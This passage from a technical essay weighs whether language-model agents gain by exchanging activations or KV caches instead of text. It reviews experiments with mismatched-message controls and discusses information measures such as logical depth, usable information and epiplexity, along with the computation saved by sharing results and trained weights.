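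When sender and receiver have different weights, activations can give the receiver new information even about a text that both have read. A model trained on medical records might link "flat nails" and "trouble swallowing" in a patient's notes to a lack of iron, and its activations would reflect that link. A general model with the same notes couldn't recompute those activations, because they depend partly on knowledge in the medical model's weights. It is unclear how many useful bits this adds, since the raw size of the activations is no better a measure of them here than it is between copies.

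The receiver also has more trouble reading such activations. Deng and colleagues trained one small add-on that let a model use caches from its own copies. The add-on worked just as well with a close relative of the model, whose caches had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's own (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). With another relative, at 0.9933, the benefit almost vanished. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) does connect more distant models, but each new pair needs its own trained adapter. So the models that could add the most to a receiver's knowledge are likely to be the hardest for it to read directly. By contrast, a sentence such as "flat nails can be a sign of iron deficiency" takes about ten tokens, and any model that knows English can use it.

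### Why splitting up the work adds no information

A related argument concerns teams of agents. It uses mutual information, written I(*Y*;*X*), which is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces someone's uncertainty about *Y*. Suppose that *Y* is the right answer to a question, *C* is everything available for answering it, and *M* is a set of messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. The data-processing inequality then says that

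I(*Y*;*M*) ≤ I(*Y*;*C*)

A summary of a contract can't contain more information about the contract's terms than the contract does, since anyone who has the contract could write the summary.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to the choice between one agent and several. A single agent with the full context could write the same messages as a team and then use the best possible method for answering from them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

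Peng and colleagues use the same inequality to argue for latent communication, because a message's tokens can carry only a limited amount of information about the hidden states that produced them. Both uses are correct, but the inequality also limits the hidden states, because they are computed from the sender's context. Agents that exchange activations can recover some of what a short message left out, but nothing beyond what their contexts and weights already contained.

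The inequality compares ideal readers with unlimited computing power, and real models are not ideal readers. Tran and Kiela therefore expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team only if the team has no more "thinking tokens" (the tokens that models use for intermediate reasoning) than the single agent, and the single agent makes full use of its context. If the single agent overlooks relevant passages in a long or confusing text, a team that filters the text first may do better, because the inequality compares the team's messages with the whole context, including the passages that the single agent overlooks.

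Their experiments mostly fit these conditions. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. With up to 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% correct, against 37.9% for a team working in sequence and 38.8% for a team that debated. With 5,000 tokens, the debating team nearly matched the single agent, at 42.0% against 42.7%, so the single agent's advantage was often small. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent scored 29.0% and the sequential team 36.4%. In a separate test on one model, they replaced some of the context with random tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of it and clearly behind when they replaced 70%.

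The argument also assumes that one agent could have all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that if the agents' private evidence gives no information about the answer beyond what they all share, exchanging messages cannot add any. Discussion may still help models with limited computing power by making them work longer on the same evidence, but they could also do that work alone.

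When the evidence is split between agents, communication can let one of them answer a question it could otherwise only guess at. In an example from the same paper, three agents each hold one random binary digit, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One or two digits give no information about the answer, but all three determine it, so the third agent can be certain once the other two send it their digits. Those two digits would fit in a single token, and sending 229,376 bits of cache instead would not improve the answer.

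## What happens when models exchange activations instead of text?

In theory, a sender's activations can help a receiver that has different weights or hasn't read the same text. Several research groups report that activations also help in practice, often more than written messages do. But later experiments found that the content of the activations often doesn't cause these gains.

### The reported gains

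Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model at its 26th layer and replaced its activation for the last token with one that another model had computed from its own prompt. The paused model then continued to its answer. When the sender was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the message consisted of 3,072 numbers.

In one test, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. When both were 3-billion-parameter models, the receiver was never right without a message, right 69% of the time with a message written by the sender, and right 78% of the time with the sender's activation. A single model that read both prompts was right 84% of the time, so forwarding the original sentence would probably have worked better than sending either the written message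 or the activation.

The headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 27% over text, comes from tests in which both models read the same question. On 100 formal logic questions, the pair got 47 right by transferring an activation and 37 by debating in text. On 100 school maths problems, they got 64 right by transferring an activation and 75 by debating in text. Transferring activations did better on five of the seven question sets, with less than a quarter of the computation. With only 100 questions in a set, however, chance can easily move a score near 50% by 5 points.

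Some of the scores are also odd. On college biology, the sender alone got 11% right and the receiver alone 50%, but together they got 78%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the sender is unlikely to have supplied the biology knowledge for a 28-point gain. Perhaps the models often failed to answer in the required format, and the transplanted activation made the receiver use that format more often.

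In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, called a fuser, for each pair of models. The fuser translates the sender's KV cache and adds the result to the receiver's own cache for the same question. They report accuracy 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of single models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with written messages. The method was 2.5 times as fast as text on average. With one pair of small models, an answer took 445 milliseconds with the fuser and 1,596 with text, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing its 80-token message.

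In LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues, agents think without picking tokens and pass on their KV caches. Its best-known result is a gain of 14.6% over a single model. The average gain over the same agents exchanging text was 2.8% when they worked in sequence and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. On medical exam questions, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% alone, 75.0% in a team exchanging text and 75.3% in a team exchanging caches, so nearly all of the gain came from having a team. Teams exchanging caches were about four times as fast as teams exchanging text, but usually slower than a single model, taking 688 seconds against 421 on one set of competition maths problems.

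### Messages made for another question

A receiver's score can rise even if it doesn't use what the sender sent. Training the fuser might have improved the receiver, or the extra steps might have given it more computation. To test for this, researchers can give the receiver a message the sender made for a different question. If the receiver answers a question about kidneys equally well with a cache made from a question about knees, the content of the cache made from the kidney question did not help it.

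Two differences are useful here:

- gain over working alone = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message
- pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a mismatched message

A good way to produce mismatched messages is to shuffle the real ones among the questions. The receiver then gets the same set of caches, and only their pairing with the questions changes, so damaged or unusual caches can't explain the result. A mismatched message may mislead the receiver, though, so pairing gain can overstate how useful the right message is. It is therefore best to report both differences.

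*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) applied this control to LatentMAS. In the first test, only the sender saw four invented records, each pairing a meaningless seven-letter name with a seven-letter code word. The receiver saw one of the code words and had to say which of the four names went with it.

An 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when its cache contained the answer. It got 23% to 25% right, no better than guessing, when the cache held similar records without the answer. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in five models from three families, although one reached only 84% to 86% with the right cache.

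When the receiver got a cache from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 11%, well below guessing. About 64% of its answers would have been right for that other question. Receivers can evidently read a cache and will rely on it even when it is wrong.

When Cheng and colleagues put the sender's records into the receiver's prompt as a few lines of ordinary text, the 8-billion-parameter model also answered every question correctly, so both the cache and the text carried the missing knowledge. Each answer is a choice among four names and therefore conveys at most 2 bits.

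### When the receiver can answer alone

In the second test, both agents read the same standard question, as they do in most published evaluations. A copy that already has the same text gets no new information from the sender's cache, so in theory there should be little or no pairing gain, except where the sender's extra computation helps.

Cheng and colleagues measured the pairing gain, the accuracy gained by using the right caches instead of shuffled ones, with 500 questions in each of five runs. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, the gain was smaller than 2.8 points, the advantage over text that Zou and colleagues report. On school maths, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.68% with either the right or the shuffled caches. The largest difference was 1.52 points, for a smaller model on the same problems. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, showed no advantage from the right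 caches, but its results varied too much to show that any gain was below 2.8 points.

On medical exam questions, the receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it made almost no difference which question the cache was about. Replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while swapping in a cache made from another medical question lowered it by 0.4. With only the first control, a researcher might have credited the sender with 14.7 points of medical help.

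Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the same idea to LatentMAS. They split the gain over working alone into the effect of receiving a mismatched message instead of none, and the pairing gain, which is the further effect of receiving the matching message.

| Question set | Qwen3 model | Gain over no message | Effect of a mismatched message | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
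| school maths | 4 billion parameters | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| school maths | 8 billion parameters | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| competition maths | 4 billion parameters | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| competition maths | 8 billion parameters | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the message helped about as much as the presence of a message hurt, so the net effect of communication was close to zero. In the third row, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

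Zhang and Emu's samples are small, with 40 to 100 questions per test, and they ran each model once on competition maths. On that test, one question changes the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points. The two audits also disagree about the smaller model on school maths, where Cheng and colleagues found a pairing gain of 1.52 points. Their estimate is probably more reliable because it uses far more answers. Cheng and colleagues did not test competition maths, where a sender's extra thinking might help because the receiver often fails by itself.

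Zhang and Emu also tried having the receiver produce its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On school maths, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so a useful message doesn't always require a second agent. On competition maths, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20 points).

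*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, a paper from the same 2026 conference as LatentMAS, reports that removing all transfer between the agents left accuracy on maths and science about the same or better. On programming tasks, latent teams did better than a single agent but much worse than text teams. This conflicts with the programming results of Zou and colleagues, whose latent teams never did worse than their text teams. The two papers' results also differ on a matrix that converts a model's last hidden state into a form it can take as input. Zou and colleagues credit the matrix with gains of 2.3% to 5.3%, while the later paper found no significant loss without it.

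### How a fuser can help without a message

Cache-to-Cache does even worse on the mismatched-message test. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the fuser that Fu and colleagues had released for two small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the fuser raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 points, but only 0.42 points depended on getting the right message (the pairing gain). On two other question sets, accuracy rose by 12.29 and 13.40 points, with pairing gains of −0.47 and zero. LatentMAS did little better on ARC-Challenge, where it raised accuracy by 4.86 points with a pairing gain of 0.60.

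The likely explanation is that training the fuser improved the receiver directly. Wu and colleagues report that their own translation network has 1.05 million parameters and is 348 times smaller than the fuser, so the fuser must have roughly 365 million. The receiver has only about 600 million. Adding a network that large can considerably improve the receiver's answers to multiple-choice questions. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues averaged the fuser's output over messages for unrelated questions, which leaves only its general adjustment to the receiver. With this averaged output, the receiver kept 93% to 96% of its accuracy.

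As senders grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their own accuracy rose by almost 30 points, but the combined system's accuracy rose by only 3.5 points. If the receiver were learning from the sender, a better sender should have helped much more.

Wu and colleagues also trained new fusers with the same recipe, in case the released one was a poor example. The pairing gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 13 of 20 tests and within a few points of zero in the other seven. But the retrained fusers often lowered the receiver's accuracy, which suggests that the retraining didn't fully reproduce the original method, so the result for the released fuser is more informative.

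Cache-to-Cache also failed the test with invented records. Cheng and colleagues found that the receiver got 23% right whether it was given the correct cache or a mismatched one, compared with nearly 100% when it was given text. The test may be unfair to the method because only one model has the facts. *Latent Cache Flow* points out that these fusers translate token by token and therefore need both models to have the same context. But when both models have read the same question, the sender's cache can add only what the sender's weights contribute.

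A third system, KVComm, fell in between. It passes on the cache for only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test. The receiver answered about 32% of the invented-record questions correctly with the matching cache and about 23% with a mismatched one.

### What text loses

Even if receivers often ignore the content of activations, text might still lose something valuable. In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) tested this, starting from the hypothesis that models may represent complex concepts in ways they can't fully express in words. Wenzel used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to something recognisable.

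By two measures, activations carried more information than text. When a model's activations were converted to text and back, different features replaced 88% of the original ones. A simple classifier identified the concept involved 99.4% of the time from compressed activations, but only 80.4% of the time from the text.

The tasks involved the same concepts in different languages. Communicating through activations matched text on these tasks but never outperformed it, and adding activation features to the text didn't help. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form rather than meaning that matters to the task. The tasks may have been too simple to need anything that words can't express, and Wenzel calls for harder ones.

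### A message that the receiver does use

Wu and colleagues' own method, Draft-KV, shows that the content of activations can matter. It differs from Cache-to-Cache mainly in what the sender transmits. The sender first drafts an answer to the question, then sends the KV cache for the draft's tokens but not for the question.

A model's cache at each point in a text depends only on the text so far, so its cache for the question is the same whatever it goes on to answer. The cache for the draft also reflects the sender's attempt at an answer. When Wu and colleagues sent the draft's cache, the pairing gain was 28.23 points on general-knowledge questions and 45.90 on ARC-Challenge. When they sent the question's cache through the same connection, the gain fell to 0.09 and 0.17 points.

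The connection is a pair of simple linear maps for each layer that receives the message. They turn the sender's keys and values into the receiver's format, and the receiver consults them as a separate memory next to its own cache. The weights of both models stay fixed, and training adjusts only the 1.05 million numbers in the connection, in three stages:

1. The receiver has to reproduce a text that only the sender has read, working from the sender's cache alone. This makes the cache readable.
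2. The receiver answers questions with the help of the sender's draft. The draft may be wrong, so copying it isn't always the best strategy.
3. The receiver answers science questions, and the training penalises the connection if a mismatched message does much more harm than no message.

The most striking result came from pairing an 8-billion-parameter sender with a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the receiver got 37.45% right alone, 78.04% with the right message and 36.40% with a mismatched one. Better senders helped more. With a 0.6-billion-parameter sender, the receiver reached only 46.11%.

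| System | Question set | Gain over working alone | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |
| Draft-KV, 8-billion-parameter sender | MMLU-Redux | 40.59 | 41.64 |
| Draft-KV, 8-billion-parameter sender | ARC-Challenge | 53.67 | 55.20 |

Wu and colleagues tested seven pairs of models on five question sets. In all 35 combinations, Draft-KV improved on the receiver alone and the pairing gain was positive. Mismatched messages usually did little harm, so the pairing gains come mostly from matched messages helping the receiver. One exception was a 4-billion-parameter sender on MMLU-Redux, where mismatched messages lowered the receiver's accuracy from 37.45% to 25.80%.

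### Why the same draft can help more as activations

Wu and colleagues also gave the receiver the sender's draft as ordinary text. Draft-KV did better than the text in 33 of the 35 combinations, by 5.85 points on average. In the example with the large sender, the receiver scored 72.05% with the text and 78.04% with the cache.

A copy of the sender could recompute the whole cache from the question and the draft, but the small receiver can't, because it has different weights and is much less capable. When it reads the draft as text, it has to interpret the words with its own half a billion parameters, whereas the cache contains the larger model's interpretation. For instance, if the draft mentions "the second effect", the cache may already link the phrase to the right part of the question, while the small model might link it to the wrong part.

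The cache may also preserve some of the sender's uncertainty, which the draft can leave out. On ARC-Challenge, the receiver correctly answered 24.1% of the questions the sender got wrong, and got wrong only 1.1% of those the sender answered correctly. This is consistent with the receiver detecting the sender's uncertainty, though it could also have used its own knowledge.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the draft's cache preserves information that its text partly loses. That is plausible, but their comparison varies training as well as the form of the message. The connection had three stages of training in how to use the sender's cache, while the receiver had no training in how to use a written draft. Similar training with written drafts might close some of the gap.

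Text can also do better than this comparison suggests. The large sender got 75.04% right on its own. MMLU-Redux questions have four options, so the sender could have sent just the letter of its answer, which takes at most 2 bits, and a receiver that copied the letter would also have scored 75.04%. Sending the draft as text gave 72.05%, so the small receiver sometimes misread or overruled a correct answer. A single letter would have supplied 37.59 of the 40.59 points that Draft-KV added to the receiver's score, so the sender's activations supplied at most the other 3.

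In a harder test, each model had half of the evidence for a question. Draft-KV beat the written draft in all 14 combinations of models and question sets, by 6.41 points on average. With the 8-billion-parameter sender on one set, the receiver scored 42.48%, against 34.59% with the written draft and 32.28% alone. However, the written draft was only the sender's attempt to answer from its half of the evidence. The sender could have forwarded that evidence as text, as in the test with invented records, where plain text was enough for nearly perfect scores. Weak senders also lowered the receiver's score. One with 0.6 billion parameters reduced it from 32.28% to 21.91%, even with the right message.

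### Which models can read each other's activations

Activations are much less portable than text. Deng and colleagues trained an add-on using copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter receiver, for passages with the answer blanked out. The add-on worked with only one of three models closely related to the receiver. In these tests, the receiver had to pick out the useful cache from a pool of four.

| Sender | Similarity to the receiver's own cache | Answers correct | Points above the best control |
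|---|---|---|---|
| a copy of the receiver | identical | 55.0% | 31.0 |
| version trained to follow instructions | 0.9994 | 55.0% | 32.5 |
| version trained on code | 0.9933 | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| version trained on maths | 0.9810 | 10.0% | −0.5 |

For a sender from another family, accuracy was 8.0%, compared with 8.5% for a control without the answer.

Caches are so sensitive because the model weighs the stored keys against one another when it attends to earlier text, so a small change to one key can shift its attention to the wrong token. Deng and colleagues replaced keys in the receiver's cache with the most similar ones from a collection of 6,000 that the receiver had produced on other texts. Accuracy fell to zero, compared with 18% for a receiver that never received the answer.

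A receiver therefore has to keep its own cache and consult the sender's alongside it. With a single copy as the sender, accuracy was 55.5% without training and 69.5% with the add-on, about as good as reading the full passage. Hidden states tolerate more mismatch because a layer adds to them instead of making them compete, and they remained usable down to a similarity of about 0.90. Overwriting the receiver's hidden states with the sender's raised accuracy from 20% to 57% without training, but the researchers had to specify which tokens and which layer to overwrite, which a working system would have to find by itself.

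Other results suggest that training can bridge larger differences. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama sender and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen receiver, Draft-KV reached 64.67% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 35.90% for mismatched messages. Wenzel found that rotating a Llama model's activations was enough for a program to match 92% of them to the right counterparts in a Mistral model, though this simple alignment lowered performance by 3 to 10 points. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixes the caches of Qwen models of different sizes without training. The mixture can be more accurate than either model, but the caches must have the same dimensions.

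Ramesh and Li transplanted activations between model families without any translation and did at least as well as text debate in every pair. But the receiving model sometimes did better alone. Google's Gemma model scored 83.0% on writing biographies by itself and 73.0% after it received an activation from a Qwen model. Without a mismatched-message control, it is hard to tell how much content crossed between the families, even where scores rose.

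A trained connection may also work only for one kind of task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes trained channels between models that fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Interventions showed that the messages affect the receiver's answers, but reusing a channel on a different task gave no detectable benefit. Draft-KV also worked on question sets outside its training, so this limit may not apply to every trained connection.

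### Small models and short answers

Nearly all of these experiments use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion that Hinton gives for a large model. Most of their questions have short answers that contain only a few bits, and the invented records contain nothing that is hard to put into words. A fairer test of activations would use long tasks in which an agent builds up a lot of experience that is tedious to write down. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* proposes a test in which several agents write a program together, and each sees only part of the material, such as the specification, the source files or the test results.

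Better models might make more use of activations, as a more capable sender did in Draft-KV, but they might also need activations less because they understand text better. With the same 8-billion-parameter sender, Draft-KV's average advantage over the written draft was 8.1 points for a receiver with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 4 billion. Ramesh and Li also found a smaller advantage with larger models. In the game about countries, the activation's advantage over a written message was 9 points between models with 3 billion parameters and 6 points between models with 8 billion. In a second game, about choosing investments, it fell from 15.7 points to 10.

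## Why can copied weights be worth more than the new bits they contain?

When a copy of a model receives a cache it could have computed itself, it gains no information but saves the time needed to compute it. A cache often saves only milliseconds, but other messages save their receivers years of machine time. A count of new bits includes none of this saved work.

### The factors of RSA-896

RSA, a common method of encryption, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being very hard. The company that sold RSA once published a list of such products as a challenge to codebreakers. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored one of them, the 270-digit number RSA-896, with help from the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each.

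Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out at about 1,100 GPUs running at once. The GPUs would otherwise have been idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows RSA-896 already has, in Shannon's sense, complete information about its factors:

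H(factors | number) = 0

Yet a message containing the factors saves its receiver 30 GPU-years. The message needs only one factor, because the receiver can find the other with a single division, and that factor's 135 digits come to about 448 bits. A person could read the digits out in about a minute, and the receiver could check the factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

The length of such a message doesn't indicate how much work produced it. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048, a number of the size that protects real systems, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the best published method. This extrapolation implies that factoring RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years. Sending one of its factors would take 1,024 bits, so the message would be 2.3 times as long as one for RSA-896 and save about 35 billion times as much work.

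### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM Research, proposed a measure of this kind of value in 1988. The survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his argument that a message's value lies in its "buried redundancy" rather than in its unpredictable parts or obvious repetitions. Buried redundancy is what the receiver could have worked out alone, but only with a great deal of money, time or computation.

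Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the list itself, which is quick to print. The second million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, but a short, slow program computes them, so they may be deep. Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that nobody has proved they are.

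A definition of depth based only on the shortest program would be fragile, because a slightly longer program might run a million times faster. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, therefore uses two numbers. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Each bit of significance makes it half as plausible that the object was produced quickly.

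The factors of RSA-896 are not deep in themselves, since a computer can pick two random primes in moments, and their product is no deeper. But Bennett also defines depth relative to something else. The factors seem to be deep relative to the product, meaning that every near-shortest program that computes them from it runs slowly. ("Seem", because nobody has proved that factoring is hard.)

A fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, so a receiver in a hurry has to get a deep result from someone who already has it. Depth depends on the quickest way to produce an object, not on how long it actually took to form. Old rocks contain evidence of their great age, but Bennett would not call them deep if a computer could simulate their ageing quickly. Similarly, if a team spends a year on a problem that another method solves in an hour, sharing the result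 saves a receiver who knows the faster method only an hour.

### Usable information

Depth is a property of the object, whoever receives it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead start from the receiver. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that the receiver is able to use. The usable information that a message *X* gives about an answer *Y* is

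Iᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = Hᵥ(*Y*) − Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here Hᵥ(*Y*) is the receiver's uncertainty about the answer without the message, and Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is its uncertainty with the message. Both are averages of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the best method in *V* gives to the right answer. If *V* contains every possible method, however slow, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose an encrypted message states whether an attack will come on Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability. An enemy without the key has 1 bit of uncertainty about the day, with or without the message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Once the enemy reads the decrypted message, no uncertainty remains, and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit throughout, because it allows for unlimited computing power, which would break the code. In his 2013 talk *Computation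 and Civilization*, Bennett called having information without the computing power to use it "the irony of inscrutability".

By the data-processing inequality, no processing, including decryption, can add Shannon information. Xu and colleagues describe the growth of usable information as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects that description, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality applies only to ideal readers.

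This helps explain why the small model in the Draft-KV experiments did better with a larger model's cache than with the same draft as text. The cache probably held more information that the small model could use. But a representation can also contain a lot of information that is mostly unusable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that this can happen when the representation encodes an answer in a very complicated form. That is one way to describe what a model gets from an unrelated model's activations.

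According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a single message can have negative usable information if the receiver would have predicted better without it. The average in the formula above can't fall below zero, but only because Xu and colleagues assume that the receiver can ignore a message. Real models don't always do so. For example, a cache made for the wrong question pushed accuracy below what guessing would achieve.

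Usable information also has a weakness, because the amount depends on where the limit of *V* is set. A factor of RSA-896 is worth nearly all of its 448 bits to someone with one GPU and one day, but almost none to someone with 2,000 GPUs and a week. A factor of RSA-2048 would be worth at most 1,024 bits to either of them, even though RSA-2048 is far harder to factor than RSA-896.

### What a limited learner can gain from data

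Factors answer one question, while the data that trains a model can help with many. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a body of data. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to supply what the program fails to predict about the data *X*. The length of the program that minimizes their sum is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining bits are randomness to this learner. Shuffled pixels have almost no epiplexity because no program predicts them better than a trivial one. Very repetitive data also has little, because a short program captures it.

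Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers train neural networks. In their simpler method, they record how many bits it takes to encode each piece of data when the network first receives it, subtract the number it takes with the finished network, and add up the differences. They consider this a rough guide, and the result is usually several times larger than that of their more rigorous method.

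AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an example of a system whose knowledge comes from computation alone. Its input was the rules of the game and a learning procedure, both easy to write down. After thousands of hours on specialised chips, its weights held megabytes of chess knowledge, none of which counts as new by Shannon's measure.

A message that spares its receiver a long computation can still teach the receiver very little. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the result of a simple rule applied 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. With one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result perfectly. With another, they made no progress because the output looked random to them. With a third, which produced a mixture, they kept improving as they got more computing power. Generating the data took about the same amount of computation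 in all three cases, but only the third set had high epiplexity.

The order of the data matters too. A learner that reads two primes and then their product can calculate the product, but if it reads the product first, the primes are as unpredictable to it as random digits. The total Shannon information is the same in both orders. In an experiment on chess games, putting the final position before the moves made the games harder to predict, but the models trained on them extracted more structure. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether that structure is useful for a particular task, so it isn't a measure of knowledge transfer either.

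### Trained weights as finished work

Training is a computation with fixed inputs. Someone who has the starting weights, the data, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers that fix every "random" choice in the run) can repeat it and get the same result, provided that the machines round in the same way:

H(trained weights | starting weights, data, settings, seeds) = 0

For a receiver who has all of these, the trained weights contain no new bits. But receiving them takes far less computation than working them out, as with the factors of a large public number.

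Sending the training data would usually take more bits than sending the weights. Finzi and colleagues note that the random content of a typical data set is orders of magnitude larger than its epiplexity. Suppose a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, the text takes up 34 trillion bits, about 300 times as many as the 112 billion bits of weights. The data makes a shorter message only if the sender can name a public data set or give a program that generates the data, as with AlphaZero.

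Either way, the receiver would then have to train the model. By the usual estimate, which Finzi and colleagues also use, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, for a total of 8.4 × 10²² operations here. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a good one, would need about 2.7 years. Copying the weights over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second takes 11 milliseconds.

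*Latent Cache Flow* gives the full recipe for a real, though much smaller, example, an adapter that connects the caches of two small models. The adapter has 19.4 million parameters, which take up 39 megabytes, or about 310 million bits. The recipe consists of a public data set, two public models, 300 training steps, the seed 42 and a few other settings.

| What the sender transmits | Bits | Receiver's work |
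|---|---|---|
| the recipe, in about 200 words | about 10,000 | about 4.5 hours on one GPU, plus downloads |
| the trained adapter | 310 million | none |

Over an ordinary connection of 100 million bits per second, the adapter arrives in about 3 seconds. The recipe is about 30,000 times shorter, but the receiver needs hours to follow it. Rounding differences would probably also make the resulting adapter slightly different, though it would work about as well.

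Part of the recipe is the result of earlier computation. The researchers tried four widths for the adapter, each in its own run of four to five hours, and 256 gave the best overall accuracy. Telling someone "use 256" takes at most 2 bits, because it picks one of four options, and saves them three runs. People can share this as easily as machines can, and the same goes for a prime factor or a hint about a proof. The speed of the machines' link matters when the result is long, as trained weights are.

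The million invented biographies show the same trade-off. Their text is a fortieth of the size of the whole 7-billion-parameter model, but a receiver would have to train on it to get the facts into its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li got the best results when each biography appeared 1,000 times. At about 72 tokens per biography, that comes to 72 billion tokens, which would take a single chip of the same speed about 35 days. A receiver that needs the facts in its weights is therefore better off copying the model, even though it is the larger message.

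Computation saved is also a better measure than bits when copies average their weight changes. Each copy receives a message of the same size no matter how many copies take part, but to get the same average alone, it would have to process the text that all the others processed. With ten thousand copies, the message saves each copy thousands of times as much computation as with two.

### What passing a cache saves

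*Latent Cache Flow* also measured the time saved when agents share information while their weights stay fixed. Two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each received five paragraphs, and one copy, the receiver, needed a fact from each set to answer a question. Either the sender wrote a message of up to 200 tokens, or a trained adapter condensed the sender's cache into a small summary for the receiver.

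| What the receiver had | First word after | Full answer after | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own five paragraphs | 14 ms | 104 ms | 14.5% |
| all ten paragraphs | 18 ms | 117 ms | 16.8% |
| its own five and a written message | 410 ms | 502 ms | 20.5% |
| its own five and the cache summary | 48 ms | 94 ms | 25.3% |

With the cache, the receiver produced the first word of its answer 8.5 times faster than with text, which is the figure the researchers highlight, and the full answer 5.3 times faster. Nearly all of the time saved came from not writing a message, which a model has to do one token at a time. Reading is much quicker, and five more paragraphs delayed the receiver's first word by only 4 milliseconds. Forwarding the paragraphs would have been about as fast as sending the cache, though less accurate. The accuracy is harder to interpret because the adapter had been trained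 on this kind of question, and the researchers can't fully separate what it transmits from how it tunes the receiver.

Reading takes longer with long documents and large models, and whether sending a cache saves time depends on the speed of the link. Magarshak gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, whose cache takes up about 21 million bits per token. Reading a 10,000-token contract takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 seconds on the same chip. The cache for that contract is 210 billion bits, which would arrive in 21 milliseconds at 10 trillion bits per second. At 100 billion bits per second it would take 2.1 seconds, so it would be faster for the receiver to read the contract.

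### Two lengths for one proof

A large message can save a great deal of work, but a recent proof is a good reason not to treat its size as a rough sign of how much. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

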